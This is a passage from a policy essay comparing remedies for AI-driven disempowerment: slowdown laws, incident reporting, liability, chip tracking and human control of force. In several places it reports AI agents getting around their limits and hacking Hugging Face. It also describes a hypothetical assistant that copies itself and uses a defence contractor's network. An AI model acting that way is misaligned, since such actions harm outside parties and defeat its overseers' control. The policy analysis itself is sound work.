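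Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes the suspected strategy as "raising rivals' costs", in which a company accepts an expensive rule and asks the state to impose it on competitors less able to afford it. However, Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) describes Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators as credible because it is costly and binds only Anthropic. Amodei's other two steps would also bind his competitors, so they deserve more suspicion.

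Two of Biden's antitrust officials largely agree with Ferguson. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products and the law already permits legitimate cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. He pointed to the 2014 statement, and his department is considering new guidance, according to Mondaq.

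The officials are probably right that companies can already warn each other about threats. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks there is more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. But Kanter's claim that companies can make safe products without coordinating assumes that each is willing to fall behind if the others are less careful. In February, Anthropic stopped promising to pause in that situation, and the racing models in the antitrust section predict the same behaviour. Someone who fears the systems can accept what the officials say about sharing information and still think the law makes the more important agreement, to slow down, too risky to attempt.

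Khan wants the government to act instead. In *Slippery slop*, she compares self-regulation by AI companies with Meta's attempts to police itself, which she thinks served mainly to hold off regulators. She wants enforcers to use existing laws on defective products, negligence and deception, and she wants Congress to consider mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest companies. Mandatory testing would slow careless developers without requiring them to agree on anything. Break-ups could add competitors to the race, which would worry people who fear the systems. Lawsuits usually follow the damage and can't recover more than the company is worth.

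Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, are just as hostile to an exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), they call the request "a ruse", but they also propose a structure for safety talks between the companies until the federal government provides leadership.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse but doubts that the industry can restrain itself. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. In his newsletter piece *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He adds that the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

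### The companies ask for a law

On 30 November Amodei asked for a law that would bind everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", but he wants the law to require risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators. A government agency would be able to block the training or release of a model whose safeguards were too weak for its abilities. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

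On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for developers to prove their safeguards before each new stage. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a proposal by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said in an interview that week that there was "no path forward without regulation". Axios had recently reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

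A law would avoid most of the antitrust problem. In the 1950s a group of railroads campaigned together for laws that would hurt truckers, and in 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that the Sherman Act did not forbid the campaign. AI companies can together ask Congress to limit how fast they develop AI, even though it would be legally risky to agree on such a limit among themselves. If Congress sets the limit, each company only has to obey the law.

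The waiting period would matter more as AI gets better at research. Suppose a developer needs 120 days to build each model with the help of the last one. It can build six models in two years, or three or four if it has to wait 90 days before starting each successor. If AI later cuts the building time to 30 days, the developer could build 24 models in two years without the wait but only six with it. Even if building took no time, the wait would allow only about eight. However, the rule would not limit how much better each model could be, and a developer might use the wait to prepare the next model with the help of older ones.

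Anthropic is already trying a 14-day version, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It also postponed an early stage of training for its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 employees from making models more capable to alignment and security. Any company may lawfully slow down on its own like this. These steps are some evidence that Amodei means what he says, although six weeks is a small sacrifice compared with the year or two he would like the industry to gain.

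David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture", arguing that businesses building many small custom models could not afford the fixed costs. Thresholds like those in the audit laws would address much of this objection, but some safety advocates would dislike them because users can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards.

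Amodei also takes two positions that a company trying to shield itself would normally oppose. According to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wants states to remain free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and he doesn't want companies that comply with a federal law to escape liability for harm. The new rules could still hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic.

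### Who would set the pace?

There are at least four ways to organise a slowdown, and they give power to different people.

| Design | Who sets the pace | Who can inspect | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private agreement with an antitrust exemption | The companies that join | Evaluators whom the companies admit | Nobody represents the public, and other companies can refuse to join |
| Agency guidance or case review | Each company for itself | Antitrust officials, who see what companies submit | It gives little protection to an agreement on pace |
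| Agreement supervised by government | Companies propose limits and officials approve them | Officials or evaluators they appoint | It depends on whether the administration wants a slowdown |
| Limit set by statute | Congress and an agency | The agency, using legal powers | It needs votes in Congress, and companies will lobby over the details |

A private agreement would appeal to someone who expects dangerous models within months, because the companies know their own models and could start without waiting for a regulator. But every member would gain by secretly training faster than it had promised, so the companies would need inspectors they all trusted. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A rival might doubt an evaluator with that much money to lose. The companies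 could also agree on a limit so loose that it changed nothing, then point to it whenever a legislator proposed a stricter one. For people who fear the owners, a private agreement is the worst of the four designs, because an exemption would take away one of the public's few ways to challenge the deal.

Guidance leaves the law unchanged, so it addresses the fear of a cartel fairly well. Companies can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department, and officials will say whether they intend to challenge it. This procedure suits joint testing and reports about dangerous behaviour. Lawfare describes proposed guidance in which officials would promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. However, officials can speak only for their own agencies. Mondaq warns that private plaintiffs might sue anyway, and a court could find the guidance persuasive but would not have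 to follow it. Companies would take a considerable risk if they relied on a letter from the department to justify a joint slowdown, and without a joint slowdown the pressure to race would remain.

Government supervision could make an agreement safer for the public. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, US officials can sponsor agreements between competitors and give the participants a defence against antitrust claims. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. For AI, officials could attend the meetings, publish the limits and set the agreement to expire unless they renewed it. This would address both camps' concerns better than a private deal, because developers could slow down together and someone who owns no shares in them could reject the terms.

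The government would have to actually supervise the companies, though. Dentists in North Carolina once controlled a state board that told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused to protect the board from antitrust law, because its members competed in that market and the state was not actively supervising them. An AI committee that relied on companies to explain what their own models could do might also lack protection. Officials may also not want a slower pace. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Under this design, his officials could decline to approve any limit.

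A statute comes closest to satisfying both camps. It binds developers that would never join voluntarily, and elected legislators set the limit in public. The power to block a model also gives inspectors the penalties that Karpf says voluntary monitoring lacks. OpenAI has said it supports the FRONTIER Act and is open to a Senate proposal by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. But legislation takes time that Amodei thinks the world may not have, and owners with large lobbying budgets will help decide what it contains. A law that kept today's leaders ahead while slowing everyone else would still leave those leaders with most of the power.

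### Developers in other countries

An American exemption would not exempt companies from European competition law, which expressly prohibits agreements between companies to limit "technical development", though it allows exceptions for some that benefit consumers. Google and OpenAI both sell in Europe, so they might need permission there too. An American law that required each company to slow down would largely avoid this problem, because there would be no agreement between the companies.

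None of the four designs directly controls developers in China. Alberto reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI and keep America's monopoly. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei himself worries an authoritarian government might sign an agreement and secretly break it. He wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead. Chinese officials may see little reason to negotiate a speed limit with a country that is also trying to hold them back. The two governments have agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but this is closer to the 2014 cybersecurity statement than to a limit on pace.

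How much a slowdown would hurt America depends on the size of its lead. If Chinese developers keep their present speed, a six-month delay would cut a 12-month American lead to six months, but would put Chinese developers ahead if they are now only four months behind. Congress could let an agency relax the limit when foreign developers get close, but the agency would need its own evidence of what those developers can do, because American companies that wanted to go faster would have a strong incentive to exaggerate foreign progress.

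## Which remedies hold up under both diagnoses?

An agency that sets a speed limit has to know what developers are doing, so even a slowdown law depends on other remedies. The table compares the remedies discussed so far on the four tests from the first section. E marks a reason based mainly on measurements or past events, and A marks one based mainly on argument or models.

| Remedy | If systems obey their owners | If nobody controls the systems | Effect on the other problem | Once labour is worth less |
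|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | Helps buyers a little, though rivals gain most (E) | No help, because smaller companies delegate to AI too (A) | May add racers at the frontier (A) | Lasts as long as courts enforce it (A) |
| Strikes and union contracts | Help: Hollywood's writers won limits on AI (E) | Help only if developers' staff refuse dangerous work (A) | Little (A) | Fade, because a cheap substitute leaves little to bargain over (A) |
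| Legal rights at work | Help: German works councils kept people in their jobs (E) | Little help, though a person still checks dismissals (A) | Little (A) | Last longer than strikes, if legislators keep them (A) |
| Data rights | Help some creators: authors won $1.5 billion (E) | Almost no help once systems gather their own data (A) | Little, though flat fees favour the biggest owners (A) | Fade as synthetic data improves (A) |
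| Public AI | Gives buyers a fallback (A) | Helps only if the public laboratory is more careful (A) | Adds a racer if it reaches the frontier (A) | Downloaded models last, but funding may stop (A) |
| Public shareholding | Pays people but gives them little say, as in Alaska (E) | May ease the race until managers lose control (A) | Ties public income to faster AI (A) | Payments can grow as wages fall (A) |
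| Taxes on AI profits | Pay people but leave owners in charge (A) | No help (A) | Make the state depend on AI companies (A) | Raise money, but the state needs its people less, as in oil states (E) |
| Alignment with owners | Harms, because orders meet no refusal (A) | Helps with single systems but not with gradual loss of control (A) | Strengthens owners (A) | Lasts, but serves whoever owns the systems (A) |
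| Human review of decisions | Little help: reviewers often put their company first (E) | Little help: people follow bad advice from AI (E) | Lets owners blame the reviewer (A) | Fades, because checking costs more than deciding (A) |
| Independent inspection | Helps if the company does not choose the inspector, as in Gujarat (E) | Helps if the inspector can stop a model (A) | Little, if small companies are exempt (A) | Lasts while the state still wants it (A) |
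| Private slowdown agreement | Harms, because it works like a cartel (A) | Buys time if members keep their word (A) | Strengthens the companies that join (A) | Does not need workers, but members gain by cheating (A) |
| Slowdown by statute | Helps a little, because legislators set the terms (A) | Buys time (A) | May keep today's leaders ahead (A) | Lasts until the government fears falling behind (A) |

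Seven of the nine E marks are in the column about obedient systems. People have dealt with powerful owners for centuries, but nobody has lived in a society that AI runs, so there is very little to measure. Anyone who trusts only measured results will therefore lean towards remedies against owners, even if the systems are the greater danger.

The details of a law can also change which row it belongs in. *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a Republican bill, the SECURE Data Act, that would let people see and delete the personal data companies hold about them. But only officials could enforce it, so people could not sue a company that misused their data, and the right would give them very little bargaining power. The bill would also replace the privacy laws that at least twenty states have passed.

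### Choosing without knowing who is right

Suppose a legislator has to choose a remedy without knowing which diagnosis is correct. Let p be the probability she gives to the AI-power diagnosis, which leaves 1 − p for the owner-power diagnosis. She scores each remedy by how much it would reduce disempowerment under each diagnosis, and gives a negative score if it would make things worse. The expected benefit is

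(1 − p) × owner-power score + p × AI-power score.

The scores below are invented to show how the choice works.

| Remedy | Owner-power score | AI-power score | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | 3 | −1 | 3 − 4p |
| Alignment with owners | −1 | 4 | 5p − 1 |
| Independent inspection | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Antitrust is best if p is below 0.25, and alignment is best if p is above 0.6. Between the two, inspection is best, even though it doesn't score highest under either diagnosis. At p = 0.4, for example, inspection is worth 2, antitrust 1.4 and alignment 1.

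The answer depends heavily on the quality of inspection. If companies choose lenient auditors and inspection's score falls to 1 under both diagnoses, it is never the best choice, because antitrust beats it whenever p is below 0.5 and alignment beats it whenever p is above 0.4. Inspection needs a score above about 1.2 to be the best choice for even one value of p.

Someone might also double all the AI-power scores because they think people could recover from rule by a few owners but not from losing control altogether. Inspection would then be best for p between about 0.14 and 0.43. They would switch to alignment at a lower p, even though they think the AI-power diagnosis is no more likely.

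If the legislator adopts both antitrust and alignment, their scores add up to 2 under one diagnosis and 3 under the other, because each remedy more than makes up for the harm the other does. The pair is worth 2 + p, which is at least as much as inspection alone at every value of p, but it takes the money and political effort of two remedies. If she had the resources for only half of each, the pair would score 1 and 1.5, and inspection would be better. If she has the resources for two full remedies, inspection plus antitrust beats the pair for p below 0.6, and inspection plus alignment beats it for p above 0.25, so the best choice always includes inspection.

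Adding the scores also assumes that the two remedies don't interfere with each other. If extra competitors made developers rush their alignment work, and its AI-power score fell from 4 to 2 as a result, the pair would score 2 and 1, which is worse than inspection alone for any p above zero.

The calculation assumes that only one diagnosis is correct, but owners might gain power first and then lose it to the systems. In that case both scores would matter, and the legislator should start with the remedies that will be hardest to pass later.

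### Protecting people who speak up

Inspectors need to know where to look, and a company's staff are usually the first to notice a problem. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that whistleblower laws gave him little protection. Most of these laws cover people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks that worry AI researchers don't involve breaking any law.

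Better protection for whistleblowers could help under either diagnosis. An engineer could reveal that executives had trained a hidden loyalty into a model, or that agents were getting around their limits. A team at OpenAI noticed agents doing the latter weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the state's law on frontier AI, protects employees who report a violation of the law or a serious danger from a catastrophic risk. It sets the same threshold of casualties or damage for such a risk as Illinois does. It covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. In November 2026 a panel appointed by Governor Newsom recommended covering contractors and former employees too, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic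 releases*.

As written, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover both groups. It would protect anyone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

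Neither law would clearly protect an employee who revealed that her company was using AI to gain power by legal means, such as targeted lobbying. Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues mention an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right.

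Whistleblowing depends on people seeing what happens inside a company. If AI eventually does most of the research, few employees will see anything to report. An AI system that noticed a problem might report it only if its developer had trained it to.

### Reporting accidents

Incident reporting requires the company to tell the government when something goes wrong, so it doesn't depend on an employee brave enough to speak up. Officials can then warn other developers and learn which companies are careless. California requires a report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

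The first big test of California's AI safety law went badly. A state official told a hearing in August that OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The agents broke into a real company but hurt nobody, and the law counts a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it kills or injures someone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if the deception clearly raises the risk of catastrophe.

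OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wants the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break through another company's security (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Newsom's panel recommended covering more kinds of incident and cutting the deadline to 48 hours. It also wants officials to be able to order an emergency shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system.

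At the federal level, the reworked FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting, while a bill from Senator Mark Warner would make it voluntary (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A voluntary system would collect fewer reports from the companies with the most to hide. The state laws are also at risk, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to look for state AI laws they could challenge (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

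California's reporting system would do less for people who fear AI's owners than for people who fear the AI itself, because the state exempts company reports from public records requests. The state could publish the company's name and the kind of harm that occurred while withholding the details of security flaws, which there are good reasons to keep secret. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, but evidence that only officials can see does little to help voters.

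Incident reports also miss the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe. If a housing office slowly stops employing anyone who understands its decisions, no single event triggers a report.

### Making companies pay for harm

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent even harms that no regulator has thought of. A lawsuit also takes money from the owners and can force them to hand over internal documents. Liability helps under the AI-power diagnosis as long as owners still have enough control to prevent harm and enough money to lose.

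From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a revised product liability law that treats software as a product. Someone injured by a defective AI system will not have to prove that its maker was careless. California's frontier AI law is weaker on liability because it lost its liability provisions after the industry lobbied against them, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November anyway, seeking to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. The case could show how far existing law reaches.

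Liability deters the largest harms least. If a company worth $500 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $100 billion. But the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed letting courts award extra damages after near misses, to make companies pay for the greater harm they risked. The Hugging Face attack is the sort of case he has in mind.

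It can also be hard to know whom to sue. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that tries to speed up a family's internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself and consults systems from several other companies, and together they end up using a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist, and no company admits to running the one that approved the plan.

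No court awards damages for a loss of influence. Workers who lose bargaining power when an employer buys an AI system have no claim against its developer, even though this kind of loss may be the most common way AI disempowers people.

### Keeping track of the chips

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. A government could require the owners of large clusters to register them and declare what they train. Officials would then know who controls the computing power, which would help them enforce antitrust law. They could also check whether developers are obeying a limit on the pace of development, or find a system running copies of itself without permission.

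The nearest American proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to check where advanced chips are, but only after a company sells them abroad. In November lawmakers were trying to add parts of it to the annual defence bill, and Nvidia said it would make some overseas cloud providers verify the location of their chips, according to Lau and colleagues. The public would not learn from either measure what a developer in California does with its own data centre. Newsom's panel came closer by recommending that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, since a sharp rise would be an early sign that people are handing this work over to AI.

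Some owners will evade tracking. American agents spent months investigating a data centre company in Singapore over suspected smuggling, and Chinese developers could rent restricted chips through overseas data centres until the Commerce Department acted in November. Better training methods will also weaken tracking, but more slowly. California's law covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, after three years a developer could match today's 10²⁶ model with less than 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, and the law would not cover the new model.

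A chip register would also show a president which companies depend on his approval. Independent officials should keep it, under a law that limits what they may use it for.

### Should AI systems own anything?

An AI system with its own money could rent computers, hire people and keep operating after its developer had closed. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest restricting AI ownership of assets. Such a restriction would put into law Millidge's goal of stopping AI systems from becoming independent economic actors.

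Existing law does some of this by default. Courts do not treat an AI system as a person, so it can't hold property in its own name. Arbel and colleagues note that company directors in Delaware must be human. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would expressly forbid AI systems from owning property or managing a company.

Arbel and colleagues make the best case against a ban. They want the law to create "A-corps", companies that AI systems run and identifiable humans own. An A-corp could hold property and be sued, and each of its actions would carry a digital certificate. A court can't take anything from an AI system with no assets, but the systems running an A-corp would need money and computing power to achieve anything, so they would have a reason to avoid fines.

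The assets that give a system something to lose also give it power. A-corps that kept winning contracts could outbid people for land and energy, while their human owners approved decisions they didn't understand. But a ban might have much the same result, because a human could hold the assets on paper and do whatever the system advised.

Neither rule takes much power from human owners. A-corps would at least show who owns what, but an owner could put each risky project into a separate company with few assets, as shipowners have often done with each ship. Arbel and colleagues would let courts hold owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

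### Keeping people in the army, the police and the courts

Few remedies address both an AI-enabled coup and a loss of control over AI as directly as laws that reserve some decisions for people. Such a coup works because machines carry out orders that people might refuse, and these laws would preserve the chance that someone refuses. They would also stop the state's use of force from passing to systems that nobody controls.

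The laws are patchy. A 2025 Virginia law requires the judge or responsible official, not an AI tool, to decide bail, sentencing and parole. The EU's AI Act forbids police to rely solely on profiling to predict that someone will commit a crime. The main rule for the American armed forces is a Pentagon policy that has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Trump issued a memorandum that month telling the Pentagon to update the policy within 90 days and the armed forces to adopt AI faster. A statute would be safer, because a president can change a policy like this alone. California's law does not help here, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

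A rule that a human must approve each use of force could fail if very few humans are involved. Suppose each officer has a 10% chance of refusing an illegal order, independently of the others, and one refusal is enough to expose the plan. With 50 officers, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%. If one officer commands the same force through drones, the chance of a refusal is only 10%, and the leader can choose that officer for his loyalty. The law should therefore set a minimum number of people for each unit as well as requiring human approval.

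Generals will object that an army that waits for people to decide will lose to one that does not. The objection is strong in missile defence, where seconds matter, but weak in policing a demonstration or sentencing a defendant.

### Why limits on AI may not last

Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of remedy, one of which, preventing excessive AI influence, includes limits on AI's assets and autonomy. They expect such limits, like taxes on AI profits, to be mostly stopgaps, because whoever ignores them gains an advantage. If a country that restricts AI grows by 3% a year and a rival that does not grows by 6%, the rival's economy will double relative to the first country's in about 24 years. Companies face the same pressure and may keep a human in the approval process on paper while letting the AI system decide.

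They also want governments to measure the problem. Statisticians could report AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, and track how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI systems and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. These figures would help settle which diagnosis is right. If AI made most decisions but the same few shareholders could still reverse them, the owner-power diagnosis would look stronger. Measurement is also cheap and doesn't threaten anyone's growth, so the warning about stopgaps hardly applies to it.

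The other two kinds of remedy are more ambitious. One would strengthen human influence by making democratic procedures faster and more representative, requiring AI output in areas such as law to be understandable to people, and giving people AI "delegates" that argue for their interests at machine speed. A tenant's delegate could negotiate with the housing office's system, but the tenant would have to trust the company that built it. If the same few developers supplied everyone's delegates, the developers' owners would gain influence over every negotiation. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that more direct democracy would be enough, since AI could shape the culture in which people form their opinions.

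The last kind of remedy, system-wide alignment, would keep economies and states serving people even when they no longer depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a convincing picture of what this would look like, so for now it is a research programme. Until it produces results, stopgaps may be the best remedies available, and they are worth having if they last long enough for the research to succeed.

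### Should anyone be able to download a powerful model?

The case for some remedies depends much more on which diagnosis is correct. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run and change them.

The best argument for open weights, such as those of Apertus, is that nobody can take them back. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from the public. It lifted the controls at the end of the month but reserved the right to reconsider, according to Lau and colleagues. A business that depended on those models had no say, but could have kept working if it had been running a downloaded model instead. Outside researchers can also examine an open-weight model without asking its owner.

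People who fear the systems oppose open weights because of the same fact. OpenAI could contain its agents in July because it controlled the computers they ran on. If thousands of strangers had been running the same model, no one could have shut down every copy. Users of an open model can also remove its safeguards and connect it to whatever they like. A supporter of open weights could answer that defenders would have the model too and would find security flaws sooner. That may be true for software, which people can repair quickly, but the argument is less convincing for biological weapons.

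Open weights may also restrain the owners less than advocates hope. A tenants' association and a bank can download the same model, but the bank can afford to run 100,000 copies of it.

A delay would reduce the conflict between the two diagnoses over publishing a model's weights. Governments could allow developers to publish the weights a year or two after the model's first release, if inspectors had tested it with the safeguards removed. Small businesses would get a model that no one could withdraw, and defenders would have time to prepare. If immediate publication scored 2 under the owner-power diagnosis and −3 under the AI-power diagnosis, it would be worth doing only if p, the probability that the AI-power diagnosis is correct, were below 0.4. If a delay changed the scores to 1 and −0.5, publication would be worth doing for p up to about 0.67.

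### One laboratory, run by the government

At the other extreme, a government could bring all frontier AI development into a single project. This could appeal to people who fear the systems, because it would end the race between domestic companies and leave inspectors only one place to watch. Some people who fear private owners might also welcome it, since voters can remove a government but not a company's founder.

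The strongest objection to a single project comes from people who fear concentrated power of any kind. It would give one head of state control over every frontier model in the country. A researcher who refused an order could not take her skills to a rival, and a secret military project would have few outside inspectors. Drago and Laine oppose a single project for these reasons.

The safety benefit is also uncertain, because other countries would still be competing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two national projects desperate to beat each other can run the same risk as five companies that care less about losing.

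Several governments could run one AI laboratory together, each with its own inspectors and a veto over large training runs. No single leader could easily turn the laboratory to his own use, and each country that joined would leave one fewer rival in the AI race. But a government that expected to win the race alone would have little reason to join.

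## Where have the two camps worked together, and what divides them?

Some remedies have supporters in both camps. In January 2026 about 90 people from churches, unions, conservative media and AI safety groups met in New Orleans to write down what they agreed on. Max Tegmark invited at least some of them. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works mainly on extreme risks from AI. Nguyen's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) reports that the guests did not know who else was coming until they walked in, and that the organisers deliberately left out the AI industry.

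### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In March, the Future of Life Institute published the two camps' agreement, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). It lists 33 principles, although AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) gives the number as 34. The preamble combines the two camps' diagnoses, warning of power concentrating in "unaccountable institutions and their machines".

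The table sorts the principles by the danger they address. A principle is aimed at owners if it restrains companies whose systems work as intended, and at systems if it keeps control or decisions with people instead of AI.

| Aimed at | Number | Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | 17 | No monopolies; shared prosperity; no bailouts or exemptions from oversight; products of real value; democratic decisions about major changes; data rights; psychological privacy; no use of AI to escape liability; no regulatory capture; loyalty to patients and clients; seven on children, relationships and chatbots |
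| Systems | 6 | Human control; the ability to understand and override AI; off-switches; no systems that copy themselves or resist shutdown; no legal personhood; no enfeeblement of users |
| Both | 10 | No superintelligence for now; independent oversight; honesty about capabilities; no irreversible loss of options; trustworthiness; individual liberty; liability for developers; criminal liability for executives; independent safety standards; explanations of failures |

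Another reader might classify several of these principles differently. The seven on children, relationships and chatbots fall under "owners" because companies choose to build such products, but they have little to do with disempowerment. Without them, the "owners" and "both" categories have ten principles each.

The principles are also vague enough for people with very different plans to accept. Signatories agree only with their "spirit". A socialist and a libertarian can both want to avoid monopolies without agreeing on whether to break up Google. The Project Liberty Institute signed with a note that the provisions on liability and competition would need more detail. The ban on superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, is more definite. It would last until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable to build such a system, and the public strongly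 supports building it.

Among labour organisations, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute signed the Declaration. The AFL-CIO itself did not sign, and Nguyen's article carries a correction on this point. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers who warn of losing control of AI, endorsed the Declaration, as did the campaign groups PauseAI and ControlAI. So did Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. Matthew Prewitt, one of the three people behind the proposal for collective bargaining over data, also endorsed it.

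Meredith Whittaker's signature is perhaps the most surprising. She co-founded the AI Now Institute and argued in a 2023 interview with Fast Company that the biggest risk came from the corporations that control AI. AI Now itself is missing from the published list of endorsers, as are the United Auto Workers and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the former Google researcher Timnit Gebru founded. No frontier developer is listed either, though a few employees of Google and Meta signed in their own names. A missing signature doesn't prove disagreement, since some groups may never have considered the text.

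Campaigners can blame either the owners or the AI systems when they present the same text. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a petition by the online campaign group Ekō, opens with billionaires "racing to see who can conquer AI first". Someone who dislikes Elon Musk and someone who fears extinction can both sign it without noticing that they disagree.

### What the 80% agreed to

The organisers also commissioned a poll, reported in the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026). It surveyed 1,004 likely American voters online on 19 and 20 February, with results weighted to match the 2024 electorate and a margin of error of 4.7 points. Respondents chose between two statements about AI. In Statement A, AI serves people without replacing them, humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrated power, children and relationships are safe, privacy rights are strong, and companies answer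 for harm. In Statement B, AI moves fast without heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. Respondents preferred Statement A by 80% to 10%, and 73% of Trump voters chose it.

Statement A lists six attractive things and no drawbacks. Someone who cares only about children, or only about privacy, would choose it. Neither statement mentions how a slower pace might affect medicine, prices or competition with China. The institute wanted Statement A to win and published the result as evidence for its principles.

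The poll's separate questions on the two issues show how much bundling them matters. On those questions, 77% preferred human control to more independence for AI, and 69% preferred preventing monopolies to leaving large companies alone. So at least 11% of respondents chose Statement A, which promised to prevent concentrated power, but did not choose the anti-monopoly position when asked about it separately. The share who took both positions could be as low as 46% (77 + 69 − 100). The true figure is probably higher, but the published summary doesn't give it. Even 46% would be a lot of voters worried about both dangers, though much less impressive than eight to one.

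### Two fights over state laws

The camps had worked together on legislation before the New Orleans meeting. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of models that cost over $100 million to train to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down and hire outside auditors. The bill also included whistleblower protections and plans for CalCompute, the public computing cluster. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which warns of extinction, and Economic Security Project Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power. SAG-AFTRA and the service workers' union SEIU supported it too.

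Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the whistleblower protections and the plan for CalCompute but dropped the compulsory audits and the shutdown requirement. Supporters who feared the systems therefore lost more in the compromise than those who feared the owners, although CalCompute still depends on the legislature to fund it.

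The two camps' next alliance won easily at first. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Unions opposed the moratorium because states were writing rules on automated management, and safety groups opposed it because states were writing rules on frontier models. Children's advocates, musicians and many Republican state officials joined them. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

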